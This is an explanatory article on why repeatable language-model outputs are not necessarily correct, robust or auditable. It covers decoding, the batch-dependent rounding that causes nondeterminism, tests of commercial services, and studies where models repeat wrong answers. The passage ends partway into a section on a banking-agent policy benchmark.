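# Why deterministic outputs do not make language-model behavior reliable or auditable

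## What deterministic, correct, robust and explainable each mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, draft documents and carry out office tasks through other software. Many businesses that buy these products want them to be deterministic. A deterministic, or repeatable, system always returns the same output for the same input and configuration. The configuration is everything besides the input that can change the output: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt template around each request, the settings, and the serving software and hardware.

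Besides repeatable outputs, buyers usually expect determinism to bring right answers, equal treatment for customers with the same problem, and a record that an auditor can check. Whether it brings any of these depends partly on where the variation in a model's output comes from.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), a set of university lecture notes, describes generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. One different token early on can therefore change everything after it.

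The probabilities come from raw scores, one for each candidate token. A setting named temperature controls how strongly differences in score count. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "Your refund request is" and only three tokens have any real chance: "denied" with a score of 2, "approved" with 1 and "pending" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises "denied" to 87%, and doubling it to 2 lowers "denied" to 51%.

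At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. According to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, sampling at temperatures near zero behaves like greedy decoding only if a single token has the highest score. When scores are tied or nearly tied, small numerical differences in the computation can still change the output.

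In theory, a language model's scores for possible next tokens are a fixed function of the text so far. Randomness enters when the software samples a token using those scores, and whoever runs the model can turn sampling off. Writers on the subject often wrongly attribute the randomness to the model itself. Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs* calls the models "fundamentally non-deterministic", and *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same words.

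Turning off sampling leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose "denied" has the top score in the example above, but the customer is due a refund. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce the wrong word about two times in three, while greedy decoding would produce it every time. The formula has no term for whether the shop owes the money, so the shop's policy affects the output only to the extent that it has changed the scores.

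### What businesses ask for, and why

Workday, a large maker of payroll and personnel software, has put the demand in its plainest form. Cloud Wars, an industry news site, quotes its chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, as saying that business processes exist to deliver "consistent, auditable outcomes", that AI is probabilistic, and that payroll "needs to be 100% accurate". Consistency, auditability and accuracy arrive there as a single requirement. A guide for software architects from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, likewise asks for "auditability, reproducibility, and traceability" together. Its examples are loan approvals, inventory transfers and patient triage, none of which, it argues, can depend on an agent that works through the steps differently each time. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools.)

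Many developers beyond these two vendors share the worry. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that reliability was the top development challenge, based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews with deployment teams.

Buyers' request for deterministic outputs is sensible, given what they know from ordinary software. In *AI Isn’t Perfect, and That’s OK*, written for the payroll firm Justworks, Lee (2025) explains that good code is consistent by nature, giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and that engineers there use rigorous testing to make it accurate. The tests are valuable because the code is consistent. A payroll calculation that passes on Friday returns the same figure on Monday, and when it fails, an engineer can reproduce the fault and fix it once for everybody.

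Ordinary software has other benefits that depend less on repetition. An auditor checking why an employee received time and a half for a Sunday can read the rule in the code. The inputs arrive as form fields (hours, date, pay grade), so nobody can rephrase them. A manager who has bought such systems for twenty years has always received determinism, correctness, robustness and explainability together, and has had little reason to distinguish them. But the explainability came from a written rule, the correctness from testing against that rule, and the robustness from the form. A language model accepts free text, and its weights contain no line that an engineer could read out as the refund rule.

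Publications sometimes use "deterministic" to cover the other properties too. UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, says that getting AI to 100% accuracy means moving it from probabilistic to deterministic behavior, which treats repeatability as a route to correctness. The Salesforce guide says that an agent under deterministic instructions follows a defined path "regardless of how the user phrases their input", which is a promise of robustness to rewording. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the company's marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar attributed lower confidence in the models to their randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. These faults need different fixes, since a model can ignore the same instruction on every run.

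Most vendors move steps out of the model and into ordinary code rather than trying to make the model's own text repeatable. In the bank-transfer example in Salesforce's guide, code checks that the account details are present and that the amount is under the limit, and the agent cannot access the transfer function until those checks have passed. For these steps, determinism again comes with correctness, robustness and explainability, and people can read and test the rule. The model still interprets what the customer wrote and composes a reply, and the surrounding code does not ensure that it does either correctly.

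### The four properties

For example, a shop might use a language model to answer refund requests. Its policy allows returns for any reason within 30 days, and refunds on faulty goods for a year. A customer writes, "My kettle is six weeks old and has stopped working. Can I get my money back?" The assistant refuses. The shop's engineers run the same message a hundred times and get the same refusal, word for word, and each time the log lists the 30-day clause as the reason. The customer then rewords the request as "The kettle I bought six weeks ago is faulty. Please refund it," and the assistant grants the refund.

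Some notation helps separate what went right here from what went wrong. Let x be the input, which includes everything specific to the case, such as the customer's message and the order record. Let c be the configuration and f(x, c) the output. Subscripts mark separate runs, x′ is a different input with the same meaning as x, and r(x) is the reference answer required by the facts or the governing rule. The sign ≈ means "gives the same substantive answer as", whatever the wording.

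| Property | What to compare | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Two runs on the same input | f₁(x, c) = f₂(x, c) |
| Correct | The output and the reference answer | f(x, c) ≈ r(x) |
| Robust | Outputs for two inputs with the same meaning | f(x, c) ≈ f(x′, c) |
| Explainable | The output and its causes | An account of what in x and c produced f(x, c) |

Repeatability is the easiest of these properties to test, because the tester doesn't need to know anything about refunds. The refund assistant passes, but the guarantee holds only while c stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model, the assistant may answer the kettle question differently and still meet the definition.

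To judge correctness, someone has to get the reference answer, r(x), from outside the system, whether from a policy, a statute, a measurement, or a person with authority to decide. In the kettle example, the faulty-goods clause supplies r(x), and the assistant's answer does not match it. A hundred identical runs contain no more information about r(x) than one run does. When people dispute the reference answer, as they do in grading essays or ranking job applicants, correctness is harder to establish for any system, repeatable or not.

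Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate robustness with one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". They extend the idea to harmless changes in an agent's surroundings, such as a database that returns its columns in another order. When wording or formatting alone changes the answer, the failure is called prompt sensitivity, and the refund assistant has it. A robust system should still respond to changes in meaning. If the kettle were three years old, a different answer would be right. Somebody therefore has to judge whether x′ means the same as x, and close cases are open to argument. A lawyer might distinguish "has stopped working" from "is faulty", since a kettle can also stop working because the customer dropped it.

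Explainability, unlike the other three, concerns causes. A useful test of an explanation is whether it identifies what would have had to be different for the answer to change. The clause in the log does not settle this, because the log entry is also model output, generated through the same token-by-token loop as the refusal. Both messages also concern a kettle bought six weeks ago, so the 30-day clause cannot by itself account for a refusal in one case and a refund in the other. The log entry would be the same under two possible explanations. The model may not have connected "has stopped working" with the faulty-goods clause and fallen back on the 30-day limit, in which case the logged reason is true but incomplete. Or the clause may be a plausible addition to a refusal that had some other cause.

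### Why none of them guarantees another

Even a very simple system can be deterministic, robust and explainable without being correct. A program that answers "approved" to every refund request gives the same answer however the request changes, and anyone can explain its decisions completely, but it is wrong whenever the shop owes nothing.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If a shop read the string as a number and approved refund requests when the number was even, its decisions would be fully repeatable but unrelated to the merits of the requests. Adding a comma to a request would have about a 50% chance of changing the decision.

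An experienced refunds manager is the opposite case. The manager nearly always reaches the right decision, however the customer phrases the complaint, but never writes the same email twice. The manager would therefore fail a strict requirement of identical output that the hash function would pass. Skilled people can also be correct without being able to explain why. A mechanic may identify a worn bearing by ear but be unable to describe what in the sound gave it away.

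Businesses also find that a rigid rule doesn't guarantee correct behavior. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes an internal service agent that had started recommending competitors' software to customers. The company told it never to mention another firm's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce solved the problem by telling the agent to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, an instruction that leaves more to the model's interpretation.

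The properties are no longer fully independent when correctness is perfect. A system that gave the correct answer on every run and for every input would also be robust, because x and x′ have the same meaning and therefore the same reference answer. Its answers would also be repeatable in substance, though not necessarily in wording. But a system can give the same answer on every run and for every phrasing and still be wrong every time.

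Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two runs or two phrasings produce conflicting answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, and an observer can know this without having the reference answer. The kettle customer who receives both a refusal and a refund for the same purchase can tell that the shop has made a mistake without reading its policy. If the shop had instead refused a hundred times, the customer could not tell from the refusals alone whether it had made a mistake.

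### Reliable and auditable

A system is reliable if it is correct, meaning f(x, c) ≈ r(x), on every run and across the varied inputs it receives in use, including rewordings. The refunds manager comes close to this standard, but the refund assistant falls short of it even though it always gives the same output for the same input.

Researchers define reliability in other ways, which matters when a supplier quotes a score. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term for consistent behavior on the same input together with robustness to varied input. Rabanser and colleagues add predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how much harm its failures do), and they deliberately keep their measures separate from accuracy. To score the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs p, compute (2p − 1)², and average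 the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or if every run fails. An agent that succeeds on nine runs in ten on every task therefore scores 0.64, while one that never succeeds scores 1. The formula is a reasonable measure of consistency, but the refund assistant would score 1 on the kettle request, and a buyer who read that score as a measure of quality would be badly misled.

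Mohammadi and colleagues describe two other measures that do count success. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. For an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is about 43%, so the same agent can look excellent or unusable depending on the measure. A repeatable system gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so the two measures are equal, at either 0% or 100%. A tester therefore learns nothing new by running the task again and has to change the input to learn more.

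A system is auditable if it leaves evidence that lets someone who wasn't involved check what it did, whether that was right, and why it did it. Salesforce describes auditability in regulated industries as the ability to show that a specific process was followed for a specific transaction, which mainly covers what the system did. The record that Daniel Loreto, chief executive of the software company Jetify, recommends in the Stack Overflow article also mainly covers what the system did. For every step, it includes what the user typed, the exact prompt the system built from it, and the model's response.

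A record of that kind does not require determinism. It preserves one run as it happened, whether or not the system would do the same thing again. If the owner of a perfectly repeatable system stored none of its inputs, an auditor would have nothing to examine. Determinism makes a good record more useful by allowing replay, which means running a recorded case again under a stated configuration and comparing the results. That is a substantial gain, and Rabanser and colleagues are right that action sequences which vary from run to run complicate a compliance audit. With a full log and a repeatable assistant, an auditor could establish that the shop refused the kettle refund and that the same message would bring the same refusal today. The auditor would still need the shop's policy to see that the refusal was wrong, and evidence beyond the clause in the log to learn why it happened.

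## Why identical requests can get different answers, and how to prevent it

The shop's refund assistant gave the same refusal a hundred times in a row. Many commercial services would not be that consistent, even at a temperature of zero. In an early study of the problem, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They repeated each task ten times with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws). On some tasks, a model's accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher in its best run than in its worst.

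The wording varied much more than the chosen option. On a logic task, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but wrote exactly the same text for only 36.8%. A person reading those answers would hardly notice the differences, but software that looks for the answer in a fixed format might fail on some runs. The chosen option varied more on harder tasks. Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of the college mathematics questions correctly at least once in ten runs, but only 3% correctly every time.

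Atil and colleagues had no access to the providers' servers, so they could only guess that the differences came from techniques that let a server handle many customers at once. When they ran a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, without those techniques on their own GPUs (the processors that run most language models), its outputs were identical. Later work on open models supports this guess and explains, step by step, how the differences arise.

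### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens when it adds each of the other fours, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010, while the exact total is 1012.

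Language models often run at low precision, which makes this worse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 in turn gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. A model adds long lists of numbers like these in every layer before it computes a score for each token.

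The order changes because the load on the server changes. GPUs work most efficiently on many requests at once, so servers group requests into batches, and requests join and leave a batch from one token to the next. The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the row between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each processor can take whole rows, and the kernel computes a + b + c + d from left to right. Those are the two orders that gave 1010 and 1000 above. A customer's scores therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

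A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the same token on top, so the text stays the same. The text can change when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. By the temperature formula, the lead of almost six points in the first run corresponds to a gap of only 0.125 between the raw scores. That is the smallest gap BF16 can represent for scores between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step would be enough to remove it.

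Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly outputs then diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the two sets of 512-token answers. Often the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched throughout. After the first mismatch, though, most pairs of answers differed again almost immediately. In an agent, the changed token may also affect which tool the model calls.

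These rounding errors have more chances to change the answer when a model writes long reasoning first. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 setups was about 9 percentage points on the AIME'24 mathematics problems, but only about 1 point on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. In FP32, it fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. Higher precision makes rounding much less likely to reverse a near-tie, but does not rule this out.

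### Why batch size matters more than thread timing

Many engineers used to blame differing answers on the timing of GPU threads. A GPU performs thousands of additions in parallel threads. If the threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, the total will vary at random. Yuan and colleagues also wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of addition.

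In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that this explanation misses the main cause. Its first evidence is that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives bit-for-bit identical results, even though the GPU uses parallel threads and rounded numbers. Thread timing can affect a total only if the kernel uses atomic adds, which add contributions in whatever order they arrive. The computation that produces a language model's output typically contains no atomic adds.

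Changing the batch size does change the result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. Repeating the comparison gave the same difference. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests. In the notation of the first section, the batch belongs to the configuration c because it can change the output, yet the customer can neither see it nor keep it fixed.

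The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City". Both are true because Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference did no harm.

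When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, because removing them eliminated all the variation. The experiment covered only one prompt and one model, but a later experiment on other models, described below, had the same result.

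### Making the arithmetic independent of other requests

The replacement kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up lists of numbers, so that each uses one fixed order. The new kernels are slower because they can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In the company's test on a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

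vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, released the same month as the original analysis. Estimates of what these modes cost differ widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's reduced throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) by 24% to 36%, while Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's reduced it by up to 74% on larger models.

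This slowdown also affects every request in a batch, including those that do not need repeatable output. In one test in *LLM-42*, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. The server generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. At intervals, it recomputes the most recent tokens in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the results. It sends the user the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there. The check is fairly fast because a model can process a block of existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. Only requests that need determinism go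 through the check. In the 11-request test, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

CoRun keeps the batch size constant instead. Zhao and colleagues observed that most fast kernels process a request the same way wherever it sits in a batch, if the batch size is fixed. Their system reads each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the dummy tokens waste computation when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. It therefore suits large jobs, such as running a test suite overnight, better than a customer chat service with uneven traffic.

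The two teams disagree about how well LLM-42 performs when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues report that it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. In their tests, it discarded 18% of tokens on one small model and 45% on a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, where a small rounding difference may change which parts process the token. The teams used different models and loads, and each compared its own system with a competitor, so a buyer would have to test both systems on its own traffic.

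All of these guarantees assume a fixed configuration. For example, CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes to the GPU type, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs that share the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that also gives identical results on different GPU types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardized operation.

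Even within one configuration, a mode labeled "deterministic" may not be fully deterministic. Besides changing the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse stored work from an earlier prompt that began the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied all three and compared the models' raw scores bit for bit. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind, including those that changed only the batch.

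A difference in the last bits of a score often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so users would not see all of these failures. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, and used software to check a proof that such variations cannot change its scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

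### What customers of commercial services get

A company can use these methods if it runs an open model on its own servers. Most buyers instead send requests to a provider such as OpenAI and have to accept its configuration. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) measured what these customers were getting in October 2026.

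Each of Suzuki's prompts asked a model to decide whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement from US Food and Drug Administration guidance. The model had to answer with a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason, and supporting passages quoted from the documents. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 deployments, five times on each of two consecutive days. Each deployment was a model reached by a particular route. There were seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with two routes for each, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud.

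None of the 14 returned the same output every time for every prompt. Ten gave different labels for at least one prompt within one day, and two more changed a label only between the first day and the second. The least stable, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through Microsoft's Azure cloud, changed its label on 18 of the 70 prompts in one day.

Most of these customers could not have set the temperature to zero. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero. For the other 12 deployments, ordinary random sampling could explain the variation even without batching. Suzuki could observe the services only from outside and does not attribute the variation to a cause.

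Reducing the hidden reasoning that newer models do before answering may not make their answers more consistent. When Suzuki reduced it to the minimum on the eight deployments that allowed this, the number of prompts with changing labels rose on seven. For gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's own service, the number rose from 14 to 42.

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the quoted evidence changed on more prompts than the labels did. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Opus 5.5 cited a study that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In the next, it cited a different study in the same document, with two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs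 that day, it answered "Cannot determine". A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have seen a label, reason and quotation that fit together, with no sign that another run had produced a different label.

The route affected one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Through Anthropic's service, it changed its label on 4 prompts, its cited passages on 11 and its full output on 31. Through Amazon's cloud, with the same version and settings, the figures were 0, 1 and 2. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because this was the only model run at a temperature of zero. The two routes presumably serve the model differently, so testing it through one does not test it as deployed through the other.

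Suzuki tested how much the serving method matters by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single server and sending it the same 70 prompts from eight senders at once, five times each. With vLLM's batch invariance turned on, the output did not vary on any prompt. With it turned off and everything else unchanged, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on 5. A second model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, while a third could not run in batch-invariant mode. Turning the mode on made the Gemma test take 18% longer. This slowdown is much smaller than those in the *CoRun* tests, and it may be minor for a company that checks documents in bulk.

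Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic document-assessment product, and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that other services vary. That interest does not easily explain the results of the comparison with batch invariance on and off, because the comparison changes only one setting on one machine. Buyers can also repeat the test of commercial services themselves, since its requests cost about $1,300 in total at list prices.

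### What repeated runs can prove

The obvious way to test whether a service is deterministic is to send the same request several times. A single difference shows that it isn't, but identical answers are much weaker evidence that it is.

Suppose a service has given the same answer every time so far. If each run independently has probability q of giving a different answer, the probability of getting the same answer n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 45% and five runs, that is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five identical runs therefore rule out only values of q above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For this reason, Suzuki reports a deployment with no label changes as one where the test found none, rather than as stable.

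The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs. Its last two columns show how often a service that does vary would appear perfectly consistent. One assumes a service that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the other uses the 992-to-8 split over Feynman's birthplace.

| Identical runs | Rules out a change probability above | 90/10 split looks unanimous | 992/8 split looks unanimous |
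|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 96% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% | 94% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% | 79% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | under 0.01% | 9% |

If a refund assistant refused a request 90% of the time and paid out the other 10%, a tester who tried it three times would see no variation in 73% of tests, and one who tried it eight times would see none in 43%. Even the hundred identical refusals in the shop's test would, on their own, be compatible with a different answer in up to 3% of runs.

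Real tests can be weaker than the table suggests, because runs made close together are not fully independent. By both routes, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but a few prompts got a different label on the second day. Testing on only one day would not have revealed this change. Tests on a company's private server can mislead in a similar way. If nobody else is using the server, every batch contains one request, the kernels always add in the same order, and the outputs match, but they may stop matching once customers use the system. A useful test therefore spreads its runs over several days and different levels of traffic.

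Testing more prompts helps estimate how common label changes are across prompts. If none of 70 prompts changes its label, the tester can be 95% confident that the same test would find a change in no more than about 4% of similar prompts. But testing more prompts adds no evidence about any particular prompt, which has still been run only five times.

To be more certain, the buyer needs something that makes the runs agree, such as a batch-invariant mode on a server whose configuration stays fixed. Repeated runs under heavy traffic can then check that the mode works. Suzuki's Gemma server ran each prompt 15 times with batch invariance on, ten times in sequence and five alongside other requests, and the outputs never differed. For any single prompt, 15 identical runs rule out only a chance above 18% that a run gives a different output. The evidence is much stronger than that figure suggests,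 because the mode removes a known cause of variation and the outputs began to vary when Suzuki turned it off.

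## How a repeated answer can be wrong every time

On a batch-invariant server, greedy decoding gives the kettle customer the same answer every time. That answer can be right or wrong, depending on how the model distributes probability among the possible replies.

### What greedy decoding does to errors

Suppose the model has four likely replies to the customer's message. One is a refusal, "Sorry, we cannot refund this kettle", with a probability of 0.4. The other three grant the refund and differ only in their first word ("Yes", "Certainly" or "Absolutely"), and each has a probability of 0.2. With sampling, the model grants the refund 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely first word, "Sorry", so the model refuses every time. This happens because greedy decoding doesn't add together the probabilities of the three replies that grant the refund.

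Greedy decoding can also be right every time when sampling is usually wrong. Suppose the correct answer, "Yes", has a probability of 0.4, and three refusals beginning "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Regrettably" have 0.2 each. Sampling gives the correct answer 40% of the time, while greedy decoding always chooses "Yes".

In general, let A be the set of all replies that answer input x correctly, and let y* be the reply that greedy decoding builds. Then

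P(correct with sampling) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all y in A

P(correct with greedy decoding) = 1 if y* is in A, and 0 if it is not

Greedy decoding may also miss the most probable complete reply, because it chooses each token without looking ahead. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.55 but leads to ten equally likely refusals, each refusal has a probability of only 0.055. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and leads to a single reply, that reply is the most probable, but greedy decoding still starts with "Sorry".

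Even a method that always found the most probable reply would treat different wordings of the same answer as separate replies. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that choosing the most probable text is the best policy only under a scoring rule that gives no credit for anything but an exact match. If the correct reply is "Yes, we will refund the kettle", that rule gives "Certainly, we will refund the kettle" the same score as a refusal.

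Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests. In 500 of them, the right answer is split across three wordings, as in the first example. In the other 500, the wrong answer is split this way. Sampling gets an average of 300 of the first group and 200 of the second right, for a total of 500. Greedy decoding gets none of the first group and all of the second right, which is also 500. Greedy decoding is therefore no more accurate on average, but it gets the same 500 requests wrong on every run, whereas sampling has some chance of getting each one right.

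Determinism helps a tester who has the reference answers, because one run per request would reveal all 500 faults. A sampled system would pass a single test on many of the requests it sometimes gets wrong. But a customer with one of the faulty requests cannot get a correct answer from the deterministic system by asking again in the same words.

A server can also make sampling repeatable by using a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels, but the repeated answer can still be wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a request correctly, the seed selects one reply, right or wrong, and the server returns that reply every time.

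Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many replies and returns the most common answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. If each sampled reply has a 60% chance of granting the refund, a vote among 15 replies grants it about 79% of the time and a vote among 101 about 98%. But if the right answer has only a 40% chance in each reply, voting reduces that to 21% with 15 replies and 2% with 101. Voting therefore also pushes the answer to each input toward being always right or always wrong.

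*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, using 64 samples per question. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions. One question lost 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was 66. The average still rose slightly because large gains on some questions outweighed the losses on most of the others.

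### Perfect repetition on a table of genes

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested repeatability and correctness separately on a task with a computable reference answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received the same table comparing gene activity in lung tumors and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and an adjusted p-value, where a lower value means stronger statistical evidence of a difference. DESeq2, a standard statistics program, had produced the table, and Riasat derived the reference lists from it. Each model ran ten times per prompt at temperature zero.

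To compare two lists of genes, A and B, Riasat used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The table gives the main results.

| Task and comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes: repeated runs with each other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
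| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes: model with reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes with adjusted p-values up to 0.05: model with reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes with adjusted p-values from 0.05 to 0.10: model with reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 under two different wordings: lists with each other | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Ranked list: invented gene names per run | 0 | 0 | 20 |

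On the borderline task, each of the three models gave the same gene list on every run. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared five of its 20 genes with the reference, and Claude's shared none. Someone who saw only the repeated runs could not have told which list matched the reference.

GPT-5.2's low score is weaker evidence of error than it appears. The prompt was to pick the genes most likely to be real findings, based on both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence, but the reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone. A model that followed the prompt and gave weight to large differences would score badly against that reference. Gemini may have scored perfectly only because it ignored the size of the difference.

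The two tasks with a numerical cutoff require no such judgment, since the model only has to read a column of numbers. No gene in the table had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less, so the correct list for that cutoff was empty. Claude's score of 0 implies that it listed genes that did not qualify. For the range from 0.05 to 0.10, the correct list had 35 genes. Gemini's scores are consistent with a list of about 125 genes that included all 35, which suggests that it returned nearly every borderline gene in the table. Riasat reports that the models typically gave identical outputs on these tasks from run to run.

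In the wording test, Gemini's two lists shared only three of 20 genes, while GPT-5.2's shared 17. The two prompts describe different tasks, although Riasat calls them semantically similar. In one, the model is supposed to weigh both kinds of evidence. In the other, it is supposed to rank mainly by size of difference and use the p-value only to break ties. A careful statistician would also return different lists for these prompts, so the test does not establish prompt sensitivity, and Claude's identical lists are not clearly a success.

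The invented gene names are the hardest errors to dispute. When asked for a ranked list, Claude returned 20 names per run that looked like ordinary gene names but were not in the table. Invented names recurred from run to run.

Ten identical lists are no more evidence of correctness than one. Riasat's results show that perfectly repeated outputs can agree with a reference fully, partly, or not at all. The study used a single dataset and does not show how often each case occurs in practice.

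### A more consistent gate that broke more rules

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) found a similar separation in models that decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action. Each model reads the bank's policy, the conversation and the proposed action, then answers "allow", "block" or "review". "Review" is for cases where required evidence is missing.

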